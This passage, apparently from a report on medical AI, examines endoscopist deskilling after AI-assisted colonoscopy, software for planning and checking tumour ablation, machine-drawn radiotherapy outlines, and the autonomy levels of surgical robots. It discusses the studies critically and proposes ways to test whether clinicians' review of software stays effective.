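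It is unknown whether AI prevents cancers or deaths. According to Zhou, this is why the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against the software. Losing the ability to find the extra adenomas without AI would matter little if finding them does little to prevent cancer or death.

### The Polish study

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced Olympus's detection software in late 2021, as part of a trial in which it switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this to study how endoscopists performed on days without AI. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after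 the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so if AI did cause the fall, experience did little to prevent it.

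The fall was uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the whole first period had been unusually good.

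Endoscopists did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. The drop in adenomas found was therefore probably among smaller ones, though advanced growths were too rare in this study to rule out a modest drop in their detection.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). Budzyń and colleagues argue that having more men should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. But age had a much stronger effect than sex in their analysis, and the patients' younger age would have lowered the rate. After they adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.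 This adjustment is useful but rough, because it only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload might have tired the doctors. But some of the extra patients filled places left by screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier. A more serious concern is that patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and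 sex don't capture.

The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. Without figures from the same months of another year, or from centres that had no AI, we can't tell how much the rate would have changed if AI had not been introduced.

It is also uncertain how comparable the patients examined without AI were, because, as Zhou points out, the paper does not make clear whether all of them were randomised. If the date alone decided who got AI, the two groups in the second period should have been alike, and AI should have produced a clear gain. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI (186 of 734) and 22.4% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

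The assisted detection rate of 25.3% is the most puzzling number in the study, because it is lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. If they had kept their skill and the software had raised detection by a fifth, as in the trials, the assisted rate should have been about 34%. Something seems to have lowered both the assisted and unassisted rates. A change in the patients could explain this, and so could deskilling, if doctors who had grown used to the software's boxes also moved the camera less carefully, since the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the case for deskilling is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

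### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when detection software was on, which suggests they were searching less.

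The distinction affects the remedy, though the patient's adenoma goes unnoticed either way. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the picture could perhaps start again after a reminder that the software is off, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

The study prompted several letters. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on something else, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They regard this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The distinction is sensible, but the Polish results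 show no compensating improvement elsewhere. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating a hypothesis and called for rigorous trials.

In Japan, however, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline, and that the better performers improved. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that these endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggested that the AI's boxes may distract doctors with trivial polyps and cause them to miss more serious growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would be unlikely to overlook them, and that hidden differences between the patients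 were a more likely cause. This is the better explanation, but if the patients examined without AI were more likely to have growths, their high detection rate is weaker evidence that the doctors had kept their skill.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to look for both learning and deskilling. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100–1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The team counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that, unlike adenoma detection, does not require a pathologist.

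| Phase | Inexperienced endoscopists | Experienced endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) |
| With AI | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) |
| After AI | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on and made no clear difference to the experienced group. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

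Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, the inexperienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before AI. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept about half of its gain, mostly because the share of colonoscopies each endoscopist performed changed. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and only 12% in the last.

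The trial was large enough to detect some losses but not others. The team planned it to detect a five-point improvement, and enlarged it to give an 87% chance of doing so. A rough calculation from the final numbers, treating each colonoscopy as independent, gives these chances of detecting a loss between the first and last phases:

| True loss | Experienced group | Inexperienced group |
|---|---|---|
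| 6 points, as in Poland | about 90% | about 60% |
| 3 points | about 35% | about 20% |

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists as large as the one reported in the Polish study. It is much weaker evidence against a loss half that size, which would still matter across thousands of patients.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided work while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is gone, which would make it more like a habit than a lost ability. The decline among the Polish doctors may also have been mainly in finding small adenomas, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it might have missed the same decline. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, perhaps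 because they paid little attention to it. If so, it had little chance to change how they worked.

The less experienced doctors began the last phase well over a year after the first, and people at that stage often improve with practice. We can't tell whether the software held some of them back, because there was no comparison group who practised for as long without AI.

### When better assisted results can still leave patients worse off

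Suppose that deskilling is real. Whether AI still benefits patients overall then depends on how often doctors work without it. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *a* the rate with AI and *n* the unaided rate after doctors have grown used to it. If a share *u* of procedures runs without AI, the average detection rate is

*a*(1 − *u*) + *nu*

and it falls below the old rate when *u* is greater than (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *n*).

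The Polish rates were 28.4% before and 22.4% after. If AI raises detection by a fifth from the old rate, to 34.1%, the threshold is 5.7/11.7, or about 49%. The table compares this with the assisted rate that the Polish centres recorded.

| Share of procedures without AI | Average if AI gives 34.1% | Average if AI gives 25.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| 25% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| 49% | 28.4% | 23.9% |
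| 75% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

On the optimistic assumption, deskilling is a poor reason to reject AI for a hospital that can use it in nearly all procedures. If AI were missing from 5% of procedures, average detection would still be 33.5%. But the patients in that 5% would be worse off than before the hospital adopted AI, and so would patients at any clinic without the software where the same doctors also worked.

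With the recorded rate, there is no threshold, because the average stays below 28.4% even if AI is always on. This would be alarming if AI had caused the whole decline, but if the patients changed, the old 28.4% is the wrong rate to compare against.

Assuming a gain from 28.4% may also be too generous. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in some earlier trials, the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working unaided because they used AI with other patients. Those trials would then overestimate AI's benefit. A gain of one fifth from 22.4% would give 26.9%, which is close to what the Polish centres recorded. Zhou replies that their suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. This check seems worth doing because it could change the estimate of AI's benefit and would not require new patients.

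### What a supervision rule takes for granted

In colonoscopy, the endoscopist searches the image independently to catch polyps the software misses. If the software marks 80% of the polyps in view and the endoscopist finds half of the rest, together they miss 10%. If the endoscopist comes to rely on the software's marks and finds only 30% of the unmarked polyps, they miss 14%. Both cases meet a rule that requires a qualified endoscopist to perform the procedure, because a qualification reflects what a doctor could do when they earned it.

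This is a problem for supporters of expert supervision, because the arrangement they favour might slowly weaken the expert skill it depends on. They still have reason to keep the requirement, since an endoscopist who finds 30% of the unmarked polyps is better than nobody looking for them. But they would need to accept that hospitals must maintain and measure that skill.

The simplest way for doctors to keep this skill is to practise without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI turned off, in routine work or in simulation. If AI improves detection, patients examined during those periods lose that benefit, so a hospital would have to justify the practice by its value to later patients. Simulation avoids this problem. Watching recorded video could maintain a doctor's ability to recognise polyps, but gives no practice in steering the camera. Nobody has yet shown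 how much of either kind of practice is enough.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because good assisted results could hide a decline in unaided ones. Detecting a decline in an individual doctor would be difficult, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before AI and another 820 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged 76 each in total across the two periods. Hospitals could pool results from many doctors, but this would reveal only a general decline, not which doctors need help. Testing individuals on recorded video would be more efficient, because most of the clips could contain a polyp that experts had already confirmed.

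*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets out six statements. Endoscopists should have basic competence in standard procedures, understand how AI works, know the biases that affect people who use it, and not rely on it exclusively. Societies should develop practical training, and hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. At least 90% of voters agreed with each of the first four statements, but the society classed all six as expert opinion because it found no prospective studies to grade. The curriculum is a reasonable starting point, and the last statement is the most useful here because monitoring could show whether the training has worked.

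### Trainees who never acquire the skill

A doctor who learns with AI from the start might never develop the skill. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. They add that current devices do not warn the endoscopist when part of the bowel wall may be hidden or the withdrawal is too quick, so a trainee who relies on the software could pick up bad habits. They propose sessions without AI, formal tests of competence and teaching on the growths that AI handles less well.

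There is little evidence on whether they are right. The less experienced Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned the basics without the software. Their results suggest that AI helps junior doctors while it is on, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving them priority access to it. The reply to Henry and East cites a retrospective study in which trainees who had learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies. This is encouraging, but the groups may again have differed in hidden ways. Mori and colleagues considered whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after mastering the basics, but found too little evidence to make a recommendation.

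A trial could settle this by randomising new trainees to learn with or without AI, then testing all of them without it. Until then, teaching the basics first seems safer, because waiting until a trainee has done 200 colonoscopies delays AI's help by only a few months, while a trainee who has never learned to search may have to unlearn years of habit.

### Whether the skill is worth keeping

Some people would accept the loss. Van de Sande and colleagues compare a well-managed change in skills to the arrival of calculators and autopilot. Allan Tucker, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre, describes one side of the debate as asking "who cares" if doctors and AI together find more cancer. He also says that the Polish paper indicates that AI still finds more cancers overall. The paper's figures don't support this, since they mainly concern adenomas and the detection rate with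 AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. The argument could still be right. Medicine has abandoned many skills for better methods, and making every doctor maintain obsolete skills leaves less time to learn more useful ones.

This argument applies fairly well to colonoscopy. Most colonoscopies are planned, so if the software fails, for example after a cyberattack, the hospital can often postpone them, whereas a surgeon who must take over from a robot halfway through an operation can't wait. An endoscopist who could find small adenomas only with AI would therefore be less dangerous than they sound, provided that the software was reliable and clinics without it became rare.

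The argument is weaker for growths that the software often misses. Sessile serrated lesions are flat, pale polyps, often covered in mucus, and Saridakis and colleagues attribute an estimated 15–30% of bowel cancers to the pathway that includes them. Levartovsky and Kopylov report that AI has improved the detection of serrated polyps less than that of adenomas. The Polish researchers left serrated lesions out of their detection rate, and they accept that any deskilling might be worse for these lesions because they take more effort to recognise. A hospital could accept its doctors getting worse at finding ordinary adenomas without AI only if they did not also get worse at finding serrated lesions. They probably would, because finding either depends on the same careful look at the bowel wall.

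## Tumour ablation: software that proposes the needle path and checks the result

Thermal ablation destroys a tumour inside the body with heat or cold. The doctor can check the software's proposed needle path before the needle goes in, whereas an endoscopist has to catch the software's mistakes while steering the camera. Afterwards, software can also check whether the treatment has covered the whole tumour.

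### How a liver ablation works

The operator, usually an interventional radiologist, first decides whether ablation suits the patient. According to *Prospective Registry Study on Thermal Liver Ablation*, European guidelines recommend ablation as a first treatment for early cancers that began in the liver. For patients with a few bowel-cancer metastases of up to 3 cm, survival after ablation is no worse than after surgery, and they have fewer complications and a shorter hospital stay. Almashni, Fayek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving and novel applications of artificial intelligence in interventional oncology*, describe a model that helps doctors choose between ablation and keyhole surgery. Patients who received the treatment it favoured had fewer early recurrences, but patients whose doctors went against it may have had other problems. Most such models are still experimental, and they can't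 determine how much extra risk of recurrence a patient would accept to avoid an operation.

The radiologist then plans the needle's path. Large tumours may need several overlapping zones of heat, which makes planning slow. *Planning Non‐Linear Trajectories for No‐Touch Thermal Ablation Using Passive Steerable Needle* reports that planning several straight needles by hand took about an hour per case. Almashni and colleagues cite software that predicted the best probe position with up to 78% accuracy, needed little manual adjustment and shortened preparation.

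Next the radiologist inserts the needle, guided by CT or ultrasound and sometimes helped by a robot that holds the needle guide at the planned angle. With the robot in *Evaluation of a New CT-Guided Robotic System for Percutaneous Needle Insertion*, the radiologist marks the target and the entry point, and software calculates the path between them. The robot's arm moves only after the radiologist confirms that the path avoids bone and critical structures. Once the needle is in, the radiologist compares its position with the plan and starts heating the tumour only if satisfied. Several planning and robotic systems are on sale in Europe, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, but software that tracks the needle live and corrects for breathing is still largely experimental.

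Microwaves or radio waves then heat the tissue around the needle tip, or a freezing probe forms a ball of ice there. The radiologist decides how much energy to deliver and whether to move the needle for another round. Programs can predict the size of the destroyed zone. Mariotti and colleagues report moderate to good agreement between the predicted and actual sizes, though less in uneven tissue. Many planning programs also perform poorly when needles are close together, because heat from each one affects the others.

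Finally, the radiologist takes another scan to check whether the destroyed zone extends beyond the tumour on every side. This margin is needed because cancer cells too few to see may lie just outside the tumour's visible edge. *Virtual Treatment Zone From Cone Beam CT Commonly Alters Treatment Plan* cites a European standard of 5–10 mm. The margin's width at its narrowest point is called the minimal ablative margin.

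Reviewers disagree about how mature the software is. *Artificial Intelligence in Thermal Ablation* gives its top grade, "active or validated use", to both planning and margin checking for microwave treatment, but rates planning for freezing treatment as in early development. Almashni and colleagues describe margin-checking software as promising in retrospective studies but not yet standard practice. Margin checking is probably more mature than planning, because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial.

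### How software ranks needle paths

Planning software typically begins with thousands of straight lines from the skin to the tumour. It discards those that break an absolute rule, such as never crossing a major vessel, and ranks the rest by how well they meet a set of preferences. *An Automatic Needle Puncture Path-Planning Method for Thermal Ablation of Lung Tumors* describes the absolute rules as hard constraints and the preferences as soft constraints.

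The ranking comes from a cost function, often a weighted sum:

cost = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* measures one disadvantage of the path, and each *w* sets how much that disadvantage counts. The path with the lowest cost ranks first. In a patent application from the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF, 2024), some rules concern the risk of hitting a critical structure, while others reflect physicians' usual practice on needle angle and path length.

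The weights can determine which needle path the software proposes. In this invented example, the length penalty is the path's length in millimetres divided by 100. The vessel penalty falls from 1 for a path that touches a vessel to 0 for one at least 10 mm away.

| Path | Length | Distance from vessel | Cost with weights of 0.8 for length and 0.2 for vessel | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
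| A | 60 mm | 4 mm | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 85 mm | 12 mm | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The software ranks the shorter path first if length counts most, and the path further from the vessel first if length and distance from the vessel count equally. The anatomy is the same in both cases, so a radiologist who sees only the top-ranked path can't tell that a small change in the weights would have reversed the order.

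One solution is to show more than one path. *Design of Path-Planning System for Interventional Thermal Ablation of Liver Tumors* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines a weighted sum with Pareto ranking, which favours paths that no other path beats on every criterion. Paths A and B would both pass this test, and the radiologist would choose between them. *Automatic trajectory planning for stereotactic radiofrequency ablation in non-discrete search space* (Lukes, Bale and Freysinger, 2025) describes a program that also offers the radiologist several safe plans. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good plans to look for better ones.

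Developers find it hard to choose the right weights before they try a program on patients. In the first human study of the lung-biopsy robot in Liu and colleagues' review, for example, the path-ranking formula still needed work before routine use. Researchers also have no gold standard for judging a path, so they often compare the software's choice with an expert's. Almashni and colleagues report that recent lung-biopsy programs matched or outperformed the expert's path in over 85% of cases, but the expert's path was better in the rest.

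A badly weighted formula will make the same kind of mistake in every patient with similar anatomy. When a radiologist rejects a faulty needle path, the hospital needs to record the reason and tell the manufacturer, because the rejection alone protects only that patient.

### What the ranking leaves out

A cost function can include only factors that someone has expressed as numbers. The radiologist may know of others, such as that the patient can't lie on his side for an hour, or that an earlier operation has left the bowel stuck to the liver. If the rest of the liver works poorly, sparing healthy tissue may matter more than usual.

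The tumour's biology can also change the plan. *Interventional Oncology for Colorectal Liver Metastases* reports a recommended margin of at least 10 mm for metastases with a mutation in the KRAS gene. Doctors usually learn about the mutation from a laboratory test, not from the CT scan. A needle position that suits a 5 mm margin might heat a bile duct when the margin is widened to 10 mm, so software that isn't given the mutation result could rank the wrong plan first.

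Engineers could add some of this information to the software. KRAS status is a simple entry on a form, and a program could reject any path that requires the patient to lie on his side. Engineers would find it harder to settle in advance how a patient weighs a higher chance of recurrence against a higher chance of bile duct injury, because people with the same anatomy can reasonably choose differently.

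However, the radiologist's extra knowledge isn't always an advantage. Someone who has always used steep, short paths may reject a long, slanting one only because it is unfamiliar. That override is wrong if the rejected path was safer. Asking radiologists for a short written reason when they reject a path would help to separate relevant knowledge from habit.

### When software checks the radiologist

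Radiologists have traditionally checked an ablation by comparing scans from before and after it side by side, but they are not very good at this. *The Importance of Optimal Thermal Ablation Margins in Colorectal Liver Metastases* cites a study in which agreement on two-dimensional images was only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another study it cites, doctors would have offered more treatment in 26 of 37 cases if they had used three-dimensional measurement during the procedure.

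Doctors may misjudge the result of an ablation because they want the treatment to have worked, as well as because distances are hard to judge by eye. *Margins matter* (Johnston and Bale, 2025) points to a natural tendency to accept the result after a difficult procedure. Software does not have this tendency.

The COVER-ALL trial tested whether software improves the check of the ablation margin. Bruno Odisio and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston treated 100 patients between 2020 and 2023 and reported the results in *Software-based versus visual assessment of the minimal ablative margin* (2025). Each patient had up to three liver tumours of 1–5 cm, and the team aimed for a margin of at least 5 mm in every case. They randomised patients only after the needle was in place, so knowing a patient's group could not affect how carefully the radiologist placed it.

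In the software group, AI outlined the tumour on the earlier scan and the destroyed zone on the later one. The software also aligned the two scans, allowing for changes in the liver's shape, and measured the narrowest margin. If that margin was too narrow, the radiologist could heat the area again. In the control group, radiologists judged the margin by eye from aligned scans.

| | Visual check (26 patients) | Software, randomised (24 patients) | Software, added later (50 patients) |
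|---|---|---|---|
| Average minimal margin | 2.2 mm | 5.9 mm | 7.2 mm |
| Reached the 5 mm goal | 15% | 75% | 84% |

The gap between the groups after the first 50 patients was so large that the team closed the control group and used the software check for all remaining patients. The software took a median of three minutes to produce its result. With the software, procedures took longer and radiologists repeated or overlapped ablations more often, according to Interventional News' *COVER-ALL trial highlights superiority of software-based assessment for liver tumour ablation margins*. Three of the 26 control patients had complications, compared with two of the 74 in the software groups, and none of the complications was life-threatening.

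In the control group, radiologists at a major cancer centre usually stopped before reaching the 5 mm goal, even though they knew about it. Using software to check the radiologists' work is at least as necessary here as having them supervise the software.

An important weakness of the trial, though, is that it judged success by the margin, the same measurement that the software group could see and act on. Patients care more about whether the cancer comes back. Within two years, tumours had regrown at the treated site in 5% of the software group and 16% of the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 120 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. This one planned to enrol only 100 in total, so it could not have settled the question even if the control group had continued.

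Other evidence makes a real benefit likely. *The Importance of Optimal Thermal Ablation Margins in Colorectal Liver Metastases* combined four studies and found that the risk of regrowth was about five times as high when three-dimensional software measured a margin below 5 mm (confidence interval 1.45 to 17.9). *Multicenter and inter-software evaluation of ablative margins after thermal ablation* compared two programs on 173 metastases and found that wider margins on either program were associated with less regrowth after adjustment for other factors. *Results from the Pan-European CIEMAR study* links use of the software in everyday practice to wider reported margins and better local control, though only in an exploratory analysis. These studies did not randomise patients to different margins, and tumours in places that are easy to treat may get both wide margins and good results. Still, wider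 margins should leave less tumour behind, which would probably reduce regrowth.

A wider margin also destroys more healthy liver and may injure a bile duct or vessel. Johnston and Bale warn that collections of leaked bile can appear after the 30 days in which the trial counted complications. One in four patients in the randomised software group still had a margin under 5 mm. For some of them, the radiologist may have decided that more heat was too dangerous, and that decision requires more than an accurate measurement of the margin.

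### How a few millimetres change the verdict

Margin software depends on registration, the alignment of the two scans. Suppose the tumour is a sphere of radius 10 mm and the destroyed zone is a sphere of radius 15 mm. If their centres are *d* mm apart, the narrowest margin is 5 − *d* mm. A registration error moves one sphere relative to the other on the screen, which changes *d*.

| True distance between centres | True margin | Registration error | Measured margin | Result with a 5 mm goal |
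|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 5 mm | None | 5 mm | Correct pass |
| 0 mm | 5 mm | 3 mm in any direction | 2 mm | False alarm |
| 3 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm towards the tumour's centre | 5 mm | Wrong pass |
| 3 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm away from the tumour's centre | −1 mm | Correct fail, but tumour appears untreated |

A false alarm may lead the radiologist to heat healthy liver unnecessarily, while a wrong pass ends the treatment too soon. The wrong pass in the table still leaves the tumour covered. In this model, the true margin is at least the measured margin minus the registration error, so the 5 mm goal is partly an allowance for measurement error. If the measured margin is 5 mm and the error is 3 mm, the true margin is at least 2 mm. If the error is 6 mm, up to 1 mm of tumour could lie outside the destroyed zone.

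Paolucci, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of measurement errors on minimum ablative margins after thermal ablation*, studied this with 15 million simulated treatments. (Odisio is one of the authors.) They calculated how wide the measured margin must be for a 99% chance that the destroyed zone really covers the tumour:

| Size of typical error | 1 mm | 3 mm | 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
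| Error in aligning the scans | 3.4 mm | 4.9 mm | 7.0 mm |
| Error in outlining tumour and destroyed zone | 3.4 mm | 5.2 mm | 8.4 mm |

If both errors are 3 mm, a measured margin of 5 mm is no longer reliable. Tumours too small to appear on a scan also increase the required margin, which rises to 7.4 mm if half of patients have one beside the main tumour. The exact figures depend on assuming simplified shapes and random errors. If a program consistently drew tumours too small, the margin would need to be wider than the table shows.

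Such an error could also make both the plan and the check wrong. Suppose the software's outline misses 6 mm of tumour on one side. The plan is to destroy everything up to 5 mm beyond the outline, and the radiologist follows it perfectly. If the checking program uses the same outline, it reports a 5 mm margin, although 1 mm of tumour remains. A second program that drew its own outline might catch the mistake, and so might a radiologist who looked at the tumour before looking at the plan.

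Paolucci and colleagues note that an experienced radiologist can correct AI outlines, but has little time to do so during the procedure. Alignment errors often cannot be fixed at that point. The tumour outline comes from the pre-treatment scan, so the radiologist can at least check the outline before heating starts. This check is probably more valuable than approving the final number, because the number can look reassuring even when the outline is wrong.

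### Whether approval stays a real check

Approving a plan in advance is one of the better forms of supervision, because a bad plan does no harm until someone acts on it. But a radiologist who has seen a long run of good plans may start to approve them without much thought. This is a concern because in the mammography experiment described earlier, the first ten suggestions were correct, and later incorrect ones misled even very experienced radiologists.

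Early results can't show whether this happens in ablation. In *Multi‐stage automatic and rapid ablation and needle trajectory planning method*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested an automatic planner in five patients, and the operator accepted every plan. Even if 45% of the planner's proposals were unacceptable, it would have about a 5% chance of producing five acceptable ones in a row. In a study of a robotic system cited by AuntMinnieEurope, nearly 71% of cases needed no adjustment to the needle's trajectory. The remaining 29% suggest that operators were still making corrections, but don't show whether they made every correction needed.

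A hospital can learn little from its approval rate about how carefully radiologists check the plans. Suppose that 2% of plans are dangerous, and that a careful radiologist rejects 90% of those and 1% of the good ones. This radiologist approves about 97% of all plans and has a 24% chance of approving all of the next 50, in which case their record would be the same as that of a colleague who approves everything without looking.

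The hospital could tell the careful radiologist from the careless one by planting errors. It could take scans from past patients, alter some of the plans so that the needle grazes a vessel or misses part of the tumour, and ask radiologists to review them. Of ten faulty plans, the careful radiologist would reject about nine and the careless one none. Radiologists may be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested. Mixing the faulty plans into a normal day's planning would give a more realistic result, provided that the system withdrew them before anyone could use them.

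Software design can also help. If the program shows several plans, the radiologist has to compare them, although plans from the same cost function will all have the same omissions. The robotic system above asks the radiologist to choose the entry point first, so the software has not influenced that choice. The radiologist may also notice a bad path on later scans, but only if they are taken before the needle reaches something important.

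As placing the needle becomes easier, it becomes more important that someone who knows the procedure approves the plan. Bradford Wood of the US National Institutes of Health says in RSNA's *The New Age of IR* that, with a robot, an untrained novice can sometimes match an expert at needle-based ablation. This may be true of getting the needle to a chosen point, but placing it within a millimetre of the target doesn't help if the target was badly chosen.

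### Machine-drawn outlines in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy relies on approval in a similar way. It treats tumours with radiation, usually from a machine outside the body. Before treatment, someone has to outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan so that a computer can plan beams that give the tumour a high dose and limit the dose to the organs. Drawing the outlines by hand is slow, but software can now draw many of them in minutes, and a specialist corrects and approves them.

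The specialist usually has more time than a radiologist does during an ablation. But a course of radiotherapy may last weeks, so an error the specialist misses can affect the dose at every session.

Two obvious measures of this arrangement are how much reviewers change and how much time they save, but both can make bad reviewing look good. Suppose that drawing the outlines by hand takes 60 minutes, a proper review takes 20 and a quick glance takes 2. The careful reviewer saves 40 minutes and makes some changes, while the careless one saves 58 and makes none. Someone who knew only these figures might conclude that the careless reviewer had better software.

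Planted errors would be more informative here too. The researchers could include an outline of the spinal cord that stops a centimetre short, or a smooth and plausible outline of the bladder that includes part of the bowel. They should also calculate how each error would change the dose, because a small error beside the tumour may do more harm than a large one far from the beams. The number of edits is a poor guide to the number of dangerous errors caught, because some corrections only reflect a specialist's drawing style.

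Adaptive radiotherapy makes the review much harder. At a treatment session, the team takes a new image, and software redraws the organs where they lie that day and calculates a new plan. Someone has to approve the result within minutes, while the patient lies still on the couch. Taking longer is not always safer, because the bladder fills and gas moves through the bowel. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes perfecting an outline, it may no longer match the patient's anatomy.

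Physicians can't easily attend every session, so some departments train radiographers, the staff who operate the treatment machines, to approve the daily outlines. A radiographer who reviews bladder outlines every day could be better at this task than a physician who does it occasionally, even though the arrangement may look like substitution by a less qualified person. The radiographer can also compare the new outlines with the ones the physician originally approved, and may be able to use the original plan if the new one looks wrong. A non-specialist attempting an unfamiliar nerve block has neither the daily practice nor an approved original to compare against or fall back on.

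The physician is harder to replace when the tumour has changed. If it has shrunk, someone must decide whether to treat only what is still visible or the whole area it used to occupy, where cancer cells may remain. Before adopting the arrangement for routine outlines, a department could test it by giving physicians and radiographers the same images and planted errors, and the same few minutes to find the errors.

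## Surgical robots: supervising a machine that acts

Supervising a robot that cuts tissue by itself takes speed as well as judgement, because the robot can do harm while its supervisor is still working out what has gone wrong. A radiologist reviewing an ablation plan has more time, and can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots do very little by themselves. With the da Vinci, the best known of them, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hand movements. Researchers grade robots by autonomy level, an idea that *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces to self-driving vehicles. The scale it describes runs from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy).

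Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a similar scale that starts at 1. They searched FDA records up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | Da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out programmed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the treatment area has a complete map |
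| 3 | Also produces a plan for the individual patient | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches |
| 4 | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | Laser eye surgery, on some scales |
| 5 | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | None |

The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later review that still relies on the 2024 counts.

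Other reviewers grade the same kinds of machine differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, presumably because a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements has no autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, although Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the lasers carry out a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues looked only at moderate-risk devices that met their definition of a surgical robot, which may be why these lasers are missing from their count. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* mentions blood-sampling robots that reach up to level 4. A robot's reported level therefore means little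 unless we know which scale was used.

A high level doesn't mean a high risk, either. One of the three level 3 robots harvests hair follicles for transplants, while a surgeon using a level 1 robot may work beside a major artery. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure.

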